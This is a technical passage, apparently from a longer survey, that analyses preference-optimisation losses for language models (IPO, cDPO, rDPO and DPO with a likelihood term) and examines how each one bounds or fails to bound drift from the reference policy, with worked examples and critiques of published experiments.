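On the unanimous pair with τ = 0.1, the IPO loss is 25 at h = 0, falls to zero at h = 5 and rises back to 25 at h = 10. If the policy overshoots the target, the loss pushes h back down, which never happens under DPO. If these are the only two responses and the reference gives them equal probability, the chosen response ends with 99.3% of the probability at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10. The coefficient τ now controls how far the policy moves from the reference, as the KL penalty was supposed to do.

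With the unseen third response, the two contradictory labels give a loss of (h − 5)² + (h + 5)², which is lowest at h = 0. As under DPO, this determines only the ratio of y₁ to y₂, so the policies (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) both reach the minimum loss of 50. A finite target doesn't constrain the probability of y₃ on an uncontradicted pair either. If y₁ and y₂ have equal probability under the reference, a policy can put 99% of its probability on y₃, divide the remaining 1% between y₁ and y₂ in a ratio of 148 to 1, and reach h = 5 with zero loss.

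Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge this in an appendix. Their proof that IPO has a unique minimum assumes that μ can produce every response that the reference can. The appendix gives an example with three responses, one of which μ never produces, and shows that the loss then has infinitely many minima. The assumption always fails for a language model and a finite dataset. Their statement that IPO always regularises its solution towards the reference is therefore true of the margin between two compared responses, but not of the whole policy.

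### The bandit experiment

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues compared IPO with DPO on a bandit problem with no prompt, in which the policy picks one of three actions and has one free parameter for each. They trained the policy with Adam for 18,000 steps on batches of nine comparisons drawn from a tiny dataset, and repeated each setting with ten random seeds.

The first dataset had three comparisons that formed a consistent ranking: y_a beat y_b, y_b beat y_c, and y_a beat y_c. DPO converged to a policy that always chose y_a, at every value of τ tested. IPO kept some probability on the other actions when τ was large. For this dataset, IPO's loss can be minimised by hand. With a uniform reference, the minimum gives y_a, y_b and y_c probabilities of about 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1, and about 96.4%, 3.4% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1. The three margins cannot all equal the target, because the margin between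 y_a and y_c must be the sum of the other two. At τ = 0.1, the minimum has margins of 3.3 between y_a and y_b, 3.3 between y_b and y_c, and 6.7 between y_a and y_c.

For the second dataset, they report that DPO drove the probability of y_c to zero regardless of τ, while IPO lowered it gradually as τ fell. As printed, this dataset contains only "y_a beats y_b" and "y_b beats y_a", so y_c never appears in it. Those two labels cannot produce the reported result, because neither loss has any gradient on the parameter for y_c. The result would follow if the dataset also contained "y_b beats y_c". The surrounding text suggests that it did, since it discusses an action that never wins and describes only the pair of y_a and y_c as unobserved. If so, the experiment is evidence about responses that appear in the data and always lose. It does not show that IPO protects responses that are absent from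 the data.

A final test had four actions with fixed preference probabilities. The preferences among the first three formed a cycle, and y₄ beat each of them 75% of the time. At τ = 0.1, IPO favoured y₄ and DPO favoured y₁. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues attribute DPO's choice to y₁'s 99% win rate over y₂, but this explanation is incomplete. If every pair is equally common, a fitted Bradley-Terry model ranks actions by their total wins. Since y₄ has the most, the exact minimum of the DPO loss would also favour y₄, so uneven sampling or unfinished training must have contributed.

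The result on the consistent ranking is sound and confirms the algebra, but only in a setting where every action appears in the data and has its own parameter. Neither condition holds for language models, and Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues leave experiments on them to future work.

### IPO's curves on language models

In Rafailov and colleagues' summarisation runs, IPO generally reached lower KLs than DPO or SLiC at the same β. With the 6.9-billion-parameter model, IPO's win rate declined little or not at all.

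The lower KL follows almost directly from the losses. In their scaling, IPO's target is h = 1/β. When a DPO run reaches that margin, the slope of its loss is still 54% of its initial value, so DPO keeps increasing the margin past the point where IPO stops.

IPO may therefore show no decline at 6.9 billion parameters because its curve is flatter, or only because its runs ended too close to the peak. Rafailov and colleagues do not report a comparison of IPO and DPO at matched KL, or at equal multiples of the distance at which each curve peaks. Runs at smaller β could help show which explanation is right, since IPO's target rises from 10 at β = 0.1 to 100 at β = 0.01.

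The smaller models are evidence against a general flattening, because their early declines also occurred under IPO, while KL kept rising almost without interruption. The bounded margin did not limit the KL, either because training had not yet reached the target or because the policy was still changing in ways that left h unchanged. The study that introduced TR-DPO, covered below, also found a decline under plain IPO.

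Other evidence is consistent with the view that IPO mainly moves the model less far from the reference model. Xu and colleagues scored three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on IFEval, an instruction-following benchmark that needs no judge model. IPO's average was 1.1 points above the supervised fine-tuned model on one of them and no better on the other two, while DPO gained between 0.8 and 2.0 points on all three. Without KL measurements, these scores can't show where either loss falls on a curve of performance against KL. But they are what we would expect if IPO training, at its usual setting, stopped before the model had improved much.

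IPO could do better than DPO at matched KL because it holds every pair near the same margin, whereas DPO can reach the same average with a few very large margins and many small ones. If those extreme pairs cause the damage, IPO should lose less quality at the same KL. Even margins would help much less if the damage comes from probability moving to off-data responses, as it did under both losses in the toy tree problem. No comparison described here distinguishes these cases.

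### One target for easy and hard pairs

*Margin Adaptive DPO* (2025) objects that IPO sets the same implicit reward gap, 1/2, for every pair. If 55% of people prefer the better response in one pair and 95% in another, the true reward gaps under the Bradley-Terry model are 0.2 and 2.9, so IPO's target is too large for the first pair and too small for the second. The paper also attributes IPO's regularisation to the understated margins on easy pairs, so correcting them would remove some of that regularisation.

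IPO's target is uniform only when nothing contradicts the labels. If the labels were averaged over many annotators, the two pairs would get margins of 0.5 and 4.5 at τ = 0.1, in the right order. But with one label per pair, the model can learn that a pair is contested only from similar pairs with opposite labels. A model with enough capacity may instead fit each pair separately and push every margin to 5. DPO has no advantage here, because it recovers the true gap only when it has enough labels to estimate p.

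Other methods let the target margin vary between pairs. *Online Self-Preferring Language Models* (2024) gives each pair its own margin by replacing binary labels with soft preferences, which express how strongly one response beats the other. *Margin Adaptive DPO* uses a reward model for similar control. Both need an estimate of preference strength, which ordinary pairs do not contain, and any error in that estimate carries over into the targets.

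### Rankings that the target is too small to correct

IPO's target applies to the change from the reference, not to the final probabilities. At the target,

log[π(y_w|x) / π(y_l|x)] = 1/(2τ) + log[π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)].

If the reference favours the rejected response by a log-ratio of more than 1/(2τ), the trained policy still favours it, even at zero loss. With τ = 0.1 and a reference log-ratio of −8, the final log-ratio is −3, and the rejected response remains about 20 times as likely as the chosen one. Gaps this large arise easily in long responses. For two 100-token responses, an average log-probability difference of 0.2 per token adds up to 20.

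Chen and colleagues found that few reference models reliably give the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one on common preference datasets. Lowering τ raises IPO's target and corrects more of the reference's wrong rankings. Setting a separate target for each pair would also correct more of them, but both changes increase drift from the reference.

DPO rarely reverses a ranking in practice, although its unbounded margin should make it better at doing so. Chen and colleagues found that Zephyr-7B-DPO, a public model trained with DPO, ranked only 42% of pairs correctly on one validation set, or 54% with length normalisation. Perfect optimisation on true preference probabilities would have given at least 86% by either measure.

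It is also unclear how many rankings a method should correct. Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, partly because longer responses have lower probabilities regardless of quality. They found that ranking accuracy and win rate rise together while the policy is close to the reference, but move in opposite directions once the policy is too far from it. Raising IPO's target until it corrected every ranking could therefore move the policy so far from the reference that its answers get worse.

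## Conservative DPO: label smoothing and its noise-corrected relative

Conservative DPO (cDPO) allows for the chance that a label is wrong. DPO trains the model to assign each observed label a probability approaching 1, while cDPO lowers the target to 1 − ε, where ε is a small number that the practitioner chooses. Eric Mitchell, who co-wrote the DPO paper, proposed the loss in a 2023 note. It applies label smoothing, an established remedy for overfitting in classifiers, to preference pairs.

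Label smoothing caps the margin on a pair whose labels all agree. Robust DPO (rDPO), a later method that corrects for label noise more accurately, has no such cap. A loss can therefore be robust to wrong labels and still let the policy drift without limit. Most experiments on these methods have tested only robustness to wrong labels.

### The smoothed loss and its stopping point

Suppose that each label has a probability ε, below one half, of being flipped. The cDPO loss gives the observed label a weight of 1 − ε and the reversed label a weight of ε:

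−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh).

PyTorch code for DPO implements this formula with a parameter called label_smoothing, and setting it to zero gives ordinary DPO. The slope of the loss with respect to h is β[σ(βh) − (1 − ε)]. It reaches zero when the model agrees with the label with probability 1 − ε, which happens at

h = (1/β) · log((1 − ε) / ε).

| ε | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
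| 0.01 | 9.2 | 46 | 460 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 | 22 | 220 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 13.9 | 139 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 4.1 | 41 |

The cDPO cap grows as 1/β, as does IPO's target margin, so it loosens as β falls. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, runs with a small β declined earliest, so the cap is weakest where overoptimisation is worst. Holding the cap at 22 when β = 0.01 would take ε ≈ 0.445, which treats the labels as almost random. ε can both estimate the noise rate and limit drift only if the two purposes happen to require the same value.

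Since log σ(−z) = log σ(z) − z, the cDPO loss is also equal to

−log σ(βh) + εβh.

This is the DPO loss plus a linear penalty on the margin. Because the penalty is linear, the cap is softer than IPO's. With ε = 0.1, the slope is −0.4β at h = 0 and never exceeds 0.1β beyond the cap, however far the policy overshoots. IPO's slope keeps growing with the overshoot. If updates from other pairs push a margin past its target, the pull back towards the target therefore keeps strengthening under IPO but levels off under cDPO.

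### The noise model does not imply a cap

The assumption that labels flip with probability ε does not by itself lead to cDPO. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, start from the exact probability of the observed label under this assumption, which gives the loss

−log[(1 − ε) σ(βh) + ε σ(−βh)].

This loss keeps falling as h grows. At ε = 0.1 it approaches 0.105 without reaching it, so the exact likelihood, like DPO, leaves the margin on a unanimous pair unbounded. The cDPO loss moves the logarithm inside the weighted average, which makes it an upper bound on the exact loss and introduces the cap on the margin.

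Flipped labels add noise but don't weaken the underlying preference. If people always prefer y₁ and one label in ten is a mistake, the best model of the clean preferences still has an infinite margin. cDPO trains the model to reproduce the 90% agreement in the noisy labels. It is therefore a regulariser motivated by a noise model, and it would cap the margin in the same way on a dataset without errors.

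### How robust DPO reverses the penalty

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues wanted a loss that gives, on average over the random flips, the same value that DPO would give on clean labels. They write L(h) for the DPO loss on the observed label and L(−h) for the loss on the reversed label, and define rDPO as

[(1 − ε) L(h) − ε L(−h)] / (1 − 2ε).

cDPO adds the reversed-label loss, whereas rDPO subtracts it and rescales the result. The same identity as before turns the rDPO loss into

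−log σ(βh) − [ε / (1 − 2ε)] βh.

So cDPO penalises the margin, while rDPO rewards it. The table shows the effect on the unanimous pair for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

| h | cDPO | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 22 | 0.325 | 0.105 | −0.170 |
| 50 | 0.507 | 0.007 | −0.618 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.00005 | −1.250 |

The cDPO loss starts to rise after h = 22, while the DPO loss flattens out towards zero and the rDPO loss falls without limit. For DPO, the gradient weight σ(−βh) shrinks as the margin grows, so training slows down. For rDPO, the weight is σ(−βh) + ε / (1 − 2ε), which never drops below 0.125 at ε = 0.1 or below 2 at ε = 0.4, so the gradient on an uncontradicted pair never vanishes.

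The extra push corrects the noise. Suppose a model ranks ten similar pairs correctly, each with an implicit reward gap of 3, and one label is then flipped. DPO gives each of the nine correctly labelled pairs a weight of 0.047 and the flipped pair a weight of 0.953, so the single error outweighs the other nine and pulls the margin down. Under rDPO with ε = 0.1, the weights are 0.172 and 1.078. The nine correctly labelled pairs then outweigh the flipped pair by 0.47, exactly the total that DPO would give on ten clean labels.

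This depends on the pairs influencing one another. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that rDPO pushes the model harder than DPO in the wrong direction on a flipped pair, and they rely on the correctly labelled majority to outweigh this. A model with enough capacity to fit every pair separately would learn the flipped labels too, each with an unlimited margin.

The losses also differ when annotators disagree. The next table gives the margin that minimises each expected loss, again with β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1.

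| Share of observed labels favouring y₁ | cDPO | DPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 3.2 | 4.1 | 5.1 |
| 80% | 10.5 | 13.9 | 19.5 |
| 89% | 14.6 | 20.9 | 43.7 |
| 90% | 15.2 | 22.0 | infinite |
| 100% | 22.0 | infinite | infinite |

At 80% observed agreement, rDPO's correction implies that 87.5% of clean labels would favour y₁, since randomly flipping 10% of all clean labels would reduce that share to 80%. From 90% upwards, it treats all the disagreement as error. The correction is right only if the disagreement it removes is error. If 20% of people genuinely prefer y₂, DPO's margin of 13.9 is already correct and rDPO's is too large.

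### The unseen third response

The two labels in the second test case contradict each other, so the linear terms cancel. For every ε, cDPO and rDPO then have the same total loss as DPO, and they also leave the probability of y₃ undetermined.

On an uncontradicted pair, cDPO, like IPO, fixes only the ratio between the probabilities of y₁ and y₂. If the reference gives the two responses equal probability, the ratio at the cap is 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion to one, for β = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. So with only two short responses, the cap hardly restrains the policy. It matters more for long text, where the margin is spread over many tokens.

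### The error bound and its assumptions

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that rDPO's average reward falls short of the best policy's by at most an amount of order

[1 / (1 − 2ε)] · √(d / n),

where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs. Noise therefore multiplies the number of pairs needed for a given accuracy by 1 / (1 − 2ε)². The factor is about 1.6 at ε = 0.1 and 25 at ε = 0.4. With ε = 0, the result becomes a bound for DPO on clean data, which they believe to be the first of its kind.

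The proof covers log-linear policies, which score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. It also assumes that the parameters stay within a fixed range, which limits every margin in advance, even though the loss itself sets no limit on them. In its simplest form, the bound also requires the differences between paired responses to span every direction in feature space. If each response has its own parameter, the third response, y₃, violates this requirement because it appears in no pair. The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude both faults that the two test cases isolate.

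The flips must also be random, with the same known probability for every pair. In practice, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tune ε by cross-validation, and overestimating it can be harmful. Suppose 95% of clean labels favour y₁ and 5% of labels flip, so 90.5% of observed labels favour y₁. With the correct ε of 0.05 and β = 0.1, rDPO's target margin is 29.4. With ε = 0.1, the target margin is unbounded, even with unlimited data.

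### Movie reviews with 40% of labels flipped

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues first tested the losses on a task with a known reward. GPT-2 large, a small language model from 2019, completed movie reviews from the IMDb dataset, and a sentiment classifier scored how positive the completed reviews were. The researchers built 10,000 training pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1, flipped 40% of the labels at random, and trained for 1,000 steps of 16 pairs each with β = 0.1.

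rDPO scored 0.99 at every checkpoint, the same as DPO on clean labels. DPO on the noisy labels scored 0.93 at step 200, fell to 0.72 at step 400 and ended at 0.88. cDPO stayed between 0.82 and 0.84. Smoothing therefore gave steadier scores than DPO but a lower final one, and Ray Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that cDPO did not mitigate the noise.

A simpler interpretation of the ranking assumes that the model treats similar pairs alike. Each loss is then in effect averaged over labels that are correct 60% of the time, and its formula gives the margin that minimises it, assuming that cDPO used the true flip rate as its ε.

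| Loss | Margin at 60% agreement | Reward, step 200 | Reward, step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| cDPO | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| IPO | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| DPO | 4.1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| SLiC | 10 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| rDPO | infinite | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The rewards follow the margins almost perfectly. On this task, losses that let the policy move further scored higher, and the clean preferences were so clear that no margin was too large. A DPO run with a smaller β would also have aimed for larger margins, and might have closed much of the gap to rDPO. Because every method used β = 0.1, the experiment can't separate the benefit of correcting the noise from the benefit of moving further.

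It also can't show whether any loss flattens the overoptimisation curve. The sentiment score for DPO on clean labels stayed at 0.99 from step 200 to step 1,000, so there was no decline from drift for another loss to reduce. A sentiment score with a ceiling near 1 may also not reflect a loss of fluency or variety in the reviews.

Smoothing did help when Ray Chowdhury and colleagues applied it to the reward model in RLHF. With proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, the final reward was 0.78 with the ordinary reward loss, 0.87 with smoothing and 0.94 with the rDPO correction. The KL penalty is separate from the reward loss there, so smoothing the labels does not directly set how far the policy may move. This may be why smoothing helped in RLHF and hurt in DPO, but no experiment isolated the cause.

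### Dialogue with an unknown noise rate

The second test used Anthropic's helpful and harmless dialogue dataset without adding any flips. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues tried rDPO with ε from 0.1 to 0.4, chose 0.1 because it gave the best accuracy on held-out pairs, and then trained cDPO with the same value. They measured the win rate against the dataset's chosen responses and reported the improvement over the supervised fine-tuned model.

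| Loss | GPT-2 large | Llama-2-7b |
|---|---|---|
| cDPO, ε = 0.1 | 18.3% | 39.2% |
| DPO | 22.2% | 45.8% |
| rDPO, ε = 0.1 | 24.3% | 51.2% |

Llama-2-13b-chat judged the first model and GPT-4 the second. The losses rank in the same order as on the movie reviews, which again matches how much movement each one allows. Because ε was tuned for rDPO only, the comparison may be unfair to cDPO. The table has no error bars, and on the smaller model rDPO's lead over DPO is about 2 points, which could easily be chance if the evaluation used only a few hundred prompts.

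Both experiments are therefore evidence against cDPO as a general improvement at β = 0.1. The results would also be expected if cDPO stopped the policy before it reached its peak, as IPO seems to do at its usual setting. In that case a smaller β would help cDPO, but testing this would require runs at several values of β.

### When some pairs are more likely to be mislabelled

Labelling errors are unlikely to be spread evenly, because annotators can tell a correct answer from gibberish more easily than they can choose between two similar summaries. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study both uniform flips and flips that depend on the example. In the second model, an annotator prefers the better response with probability σ(Δr/ω), where Δr is the true reward gap and ω sets the level of uncertainty. With ω = 1, a gap of 0.2 gives 45%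 wrong labels and a gap of 2.9 gives 5%, so a single ε cannot fit both pairs.

Im and Li analysed DPO, IPO and SLiC after a limited number of training steps, but did not test cDPO or rDPO. They proved that the error rate on new pairs stays close to zero until the flip rate approaches 50%, if the data are plentiful and the two kinds of example form tight, well-separated clusters. When the clusters overlap more, the number of examples required grows at least as fast as 1 / (1 − 2ε)², the same factor as in rDPO's bound. Their results also apply to flips that depend on the example, with an equivalent average rate and a small correction.

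Their experiments trained Llama-3.1-8B for two epochs on statements that express a certain attitude, with flip rates from 0 to 50% and ten runs per setting. As the flip rate rose, accuracy held up longer on "willingness to make acausal trades", where the model's internal representations of the two classes were far apart, than on "desire to remove safety precautions", where they were closer. DPO, IPO and SLiC showed similar trends. So a short run of ordinary DPO on well-separated data may need no correction for noise. But the experiments measured accuracy at ranking pairs, which hardly tracked response quality in Rafailov and colleagues' runs.

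Several methods replace the single ε with a value for each pair. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes this more general form of cDPO, in which each pair has a soft label that estimates the share of people who prefer the first response. At β = 0.1, soft labels of 55% and 95% give target margins of 2.0 and 29.4. DPO would reach the same margins with many labels per pair, but soft labels require someone to supply the estimates.

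Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, estimate the rate during training instead. They group pairs by the model's confidence and set each group's ε to how often the model's prediction disagrees with the label. Confident predictions that usually match the labels therefore get little smoothing. If people prefer y₁ with probability 0.8, the population loss is lowest when the model predicts 0.68, so the method is more cautious than DPO. But if the preference is unanimous, the minimum is at 1 and the cap disappears. Memorising the training labels would also push the estimated ε towards zero, though the method's running average would delay this.

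GPT-4 and a reward model both rated this method's responses above those of DPO with a fixed smoothing rate, for trained models of 7 and 15 billion parameters. The advantage held at three initial smoothing rates on the smaller model. Huang and colleagues compared adaptive with fixed smoothing at each rate, so their results don't show whether fixed smoothing improves on DPO without smoothing.

Newer methods use the model to judge individual labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026) describes RE-PO, a method from the same year that computes the probability that each label is correct and reweights the observed and reversed labels accordingly. Like the standard expectation-maximisation algorithm, RE-PO alternates between estimating hidden facts (here, which labels are wrong) and refitting the model. For example, if the base error rate is 10%, a label that contradicts the model by an implicit reward gap of 3 has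 a 31% chance of being correct, while one that agrees by the same gap has a 99.5% chance.

Such a method can greatly reduce the influence of a mislabelled pair. It can also reinforce the model's mistakes, because it treats a correct label as likely to be wrong when the model has learned the opposite preference. In its standard form with a fixed error rate, the algorithm maximises the exact likelihood given earlier, so it does not cap the margin on a unanimous pair either. *PLC-DPO* argues that some labels should be reversed and others treated as having no direction. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) learns a weight for each example by optimising a second, outer objective.

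*DPO-PRO* comes closer to the original purpose of smoothing. It allows for uncertainty in the preference probabilities and is equivalent to DPO with a penalty on overconfidence where the preference signal is weak, whereas cDPO applies the same penalty, ε per unit of implicit reward gap, to every pair. *DPO-PRO* reports better robustness to noisy preferences than existing DPO variants on standard benchmarks and a public health task, but this does not establish a slower decline at large KL.

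### Noise varies, but distance from the reference does not

None of these studies plots response quality against KL for a smoothed loss. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues varied the loss and recorded the reward every 200 steps on the movie reviews, but they kept β at 0.1 and did not report KL. Huang and colleagues varied the smoothing rate but trained each model for a fixed one or two epochs. Im and Li varied the flip rate and measured ranking accuracy. Of the four measurements that distinguish flattening from shifting, these experiments provide at most a final score and a few points along one training run.

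Smoothing could flatten the curve if mislabelled pairs cause much of the late decline. As DPO training goes on, the correctly ranked pairs lose weight and the wrong labels dominate the updates, as in the example of ten pairs. cDPO limits how far each wrong label can push the policy, so its advantage past the peak should grow with the flip rate and shrink on clean data. If the decline instead comes from probability moving to off-data responses, cDPO should do no better than DPO at the same KL, whatever the flip rate. Training with each loss past its peak, with and without added flips, would distinguish the two explanations.

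## Adding a likelihood term to DPO

IPO and conservative DPO change how the loss responds to the margin h, but neither controls the total probability of the two responses in a pair. A likelihood term does. The combined loss is

−log σ(βh) − λ log π(y_w|x).

The second part is the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) loss on the chosen response, also called the negative log-likelihood (NLL), and λ is its weight. If the probability of both responses falls by a factor of ten, h and the DPO loss stay the same, but the combined loss rises by λ log 10, or about 2.3λ.

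The term is meant to counter a well-known side effect of DPO, which is that training makes chosen responses less likely as well as rejected ones. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports that the average likelihood of both also falls on the test set. But preventing this fall might not prevent overoptimisation, because the likelihood of chosen responses also falls while a model is still improving.

### Three versions of the term

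The simplest version uses the likelihood of the chosen response, as in the formula above. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, call DPO with this term regularised preference optimisation (RPO). Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, use the same term but divide the log-probability by the length of the response. Their method is also called RPO, but the R stands for "reasoning".

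Another version of the likelihood term uses responses sampled from the reference policy. The added term is −λ E[log π(y|x)], with y drawn from π_ref, which equals λ KL(π_ref ‖ π) plus a constant. This forward KL divergence averages over the reference's samples, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's own. The term is lowest when the policy equals the reference, while the chosen-response term is lowest when the policy reproduces the chosen responses.

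DPO-Positive, which Pal, Karkhanis and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Smaug*, puts a one-sided penalty inside the logistic function:

−log σ(β[h − λ max(0, log(π_ref(y_w|x) / π(y_w|x)))]).

The penalty is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely under the policy as under the reference. Below that level, each unit of lost log-probability is weighted by 1 + λ. With λ = 5, a policy that lowers the chosen response's log-probability by 1 from the reference level must lower the rejected one's by more than 6 to reduce the loss.

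As with IPO's coefficient, the meaning of λ depends on whether the code sums or averages the token log-probabilities. For a 200-token response, a weight of 1 on the average equals a weight of 0.005 on the sum. The balance between the two parts of the loss also changes during training. At β = 0.1, DPO's upward pull on the chosen response's log-probability starts at 0.05 and shrinks as h grows, while the likelihood term's pull stays at 0.005. The two are equal at h ≈ 29, and beyond that the likelihood term is stronger. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) raises this as a general concern about a fixed weight, since imitating the chosen responses can then move the model away from the reference and itself cause overfitting.

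### Deriving the term from the least favourable reward

Liu and colleagues derive the likelihood term from a cautious way of choosing a policy. They judge each policy by the least favourable reward function that fits the data reasonably well, because a reward function learned from limited data may give much too high a score to responses that the data do not cover.

Let y come from the policy π, let y′ come from a baseline policy, and let L(r) be the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward function r on the preference pairs. For each policy, they look for the r in some class of reward functions that minimises

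η · {E[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)} + L(r).

They then choose the policy for which this minimum is highest. The coefficient η sets how far r may depart from the best fit to lower the policy's reward. If the data contain no information about a response, the least favourable r can give it a low reward, so shifting probability to that response does not raise the minimum. The baseline is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards.

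Liu and colleagues prove that the chosen policy's expected reward falls short of a comparison policy's by an amount that shrinks as 1/√N for N preference pairs. The proof assumes that:

- preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, and the true reward function belongs to the class and lies between 0 and some maximum R;
- the data cover the comparison policy, so that a reward function with small errors on the training pairs also has limited errors when it compares that policy with the baseline.

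The result's main advantage is that it does not require the data to cover every policy. But the bound contains the factor (1 + e^R)², which is about 14 for R = 1 and 22,000 for R = 5, so it is more useful for showing how the error scales than for predicting its size.

The method so far requires a search over reward functions for every candidate policy. Exchanging the order of optimisation replaces this with a search for a single reward function, where the policy is always the optimal one for that reward function. Both orders give the same value if the class of reward functions is compact (roughly, bounded and closed) and the objective is convex over it. A convex class, one that contains every weighted average of any two of its members, meets the second condition. The KL penalty also makes the best policy for each reward function unique, so both orders give the same policy as well.

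For a given r, the best policy has the closed form used to derive DPO, and the part in braces becomes E[β log Z(x) − r(x, y′)]. Substituting r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z cancels Z. What remains, apart from a constant, is

DPO loss + ηβ · E[−log π(y′|x)].

This is the chosen-response version with λ = ηβ if the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, and the reference-sample version if the baseline is the reference policy. Liu and colleagues use the chosen responses in their experiments because the data are certain to cover them.

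In practice the loss is a function of a network's weights, so the class of reward functions is the set of implicit rewards that the network can express. The guarantee therefore applies only if this class is convex and training finds the global minimum.

*Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) gives a simpler justification that needs neither a worst-case reward nor convexity. It treats the combined loss as the Lagrangian for minimising the DPO loss while keeping the average likelihood of chosen responses above some level. The weight λ is the multiplier that sets how heavily violations of this constraint are penalised. This explains what the term does, but it assumes that the likelihood should stay high.

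### The two test cases

With the unseen third response, y₁ and y₂ are each chosen once. The table gives the combined loss for the chosen-response version with λ = 0.1.

| Probabilities of y₁, y₂, y₃ | DPO loss | Likelihood term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.39 | 0.14 | 1.52 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| 0.005, 0.005, 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.06 | 2.45 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 1.39 | infinite | infinite |

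The likelihood term rules out (0, 0, 1) and leaves a single minimum at (0.5, 0.5, 0), which none of the changes to the outer function could do.

However, the minimum does not depend on the reference policy. If the reference is (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), it already minimises the DPO loss, but the chosen-response term moves the policy to (0.5, 0.5, 0), which removes y₃ even if it was the best of the three. The reference-sample version would leave this policy unchanged, as would DPO-Positive, which penalises a fall in the probability of y₁ or y₂ but does not reward a rise.

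On the unanimous pair, the chosen-response term does not cap the margin, because both parts of the loss keep falling as the chosen response's probability approaches 1 and h goes to infinity. Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with such a pair plus an unseen response. From reference probabilities of (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) for the chosen, rejected and unseen responses, DPO can end at (0.5, 0, 0.5), while the combined loss leads to (1, 0, 0). The second outcome is better if the chosen response is the best of the three, but the margin is unbounded in both. If the chosen response is long and has a reference probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, a model at the same minimum always produces it word for word, at a KL divergence of 100 from the reference.

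The reference-sample version can cap the margin because it penalises a policy for giving the rejected response too little probability. If two responses have equal probability under the reference and β = 0.1, the loss is lowest at h ≈ 2.7 for λ = 0.1 and at h ≈ 29 for λ = 0.01. The cap is of little use for long text because a finite sample from the reference will almost never contain a particular long response, and if the rejected response is missing from the sample, nothing stops its probability from going to zero.

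DPO-Positive has no cap either. It also keeps some of DPO's bad minima when the data contains no contradicting label. If the rejected response has zero probability, h is infinite and outweighs any finite penalty. A policy can therefore reach zero loss while giving the chosen response a probability of 1% and an unseen response 99%.

Examples with only three possible responses make the likelihood term look stronger than it is for language models. A language model could sample from the reference 1% of the time and write one fixed string, absent from the training data, the other 99%. Every training response would be 100 times less likely than under the reference. Because they all fall by the same factor, the margins would stay at zero and the DPO loss would stay at 0.693, its value at the start of training. The likelihood term would add log 100 (about 4.6) times its weight, which is only 0.023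 at a weight of 0.005 on the summed log-probability. This penalty makes the policy slightly worse than the reference but is far too small to rule it out.

### What happens without convexity

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, object to the exchange of order in the derivation. They accept the guarantee for the original method, which evaluates each policy under the reward least favourable to it. But neural networks do not generally form a convex class, and Proposition A.1 in their paper shows that without convexity the guarantee for DPO plus likelihood can fail.

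The proof uses a class of only two reward functions, each giving the top reward to a different rare response. With probability at least 6%, the training pairs contain neither response. Both functions then fit the data equally well, and the likelihood term, taken over reference samples, is the same for both of their policies. The loss is therefore tied, and the proof assumes the tie is broken in favour of the wrong function. The resulting policy favours a rare response that is worthless.

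A safer policy would always give a common response of moderate value. The original method can find this policy because it can return any policy. After the exchange, the method can return only a policy that is optimal for one of the two reward functions. If the class were convex, it would also contain their average. The likelihood term would favour that average, and the corresponding policy would mostly choose the safe response.

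In the bad case, with rewards between 0 and 1 and n preference pairs, the shortfall against the safe policy is at least 1/16 for any n when β is at most 1/(2 log n). For larger β, the proof gives a lower bound of about 0.043 / log n. Increasing n from a thousand to a million only halves that bound, from 0.0063 to 0.0031, whereas an error proportional to 1/√n would shrink by a factor of 32. By contrast, Huang and colleagues show that their method, χPO, keeps its guarantee on this problem.

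They conclude that DPO plus likelihood is insufficient to mitigate overoptimisation. This is correct as a statement about guarantees for general policy classes, but it does not show that the term is useless in practice. The proposition holds for every weight on the likelihood term, including zero, so plain DPO fails on the same example and the result does not show which is better. The example's class of two functions is also very far from convex, while a large network may be able to express something close to the average of two reward functions. No one has measured how close real networks come.

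The chosen-response version has the same problem. When neither rare response is in the data, neither can be a chosen response, and the two policies give every other response the same probability, so they still tie. Anyone who uses the term therefore has to rely on experiments rather than on the theorem.

### Small gains on chat models

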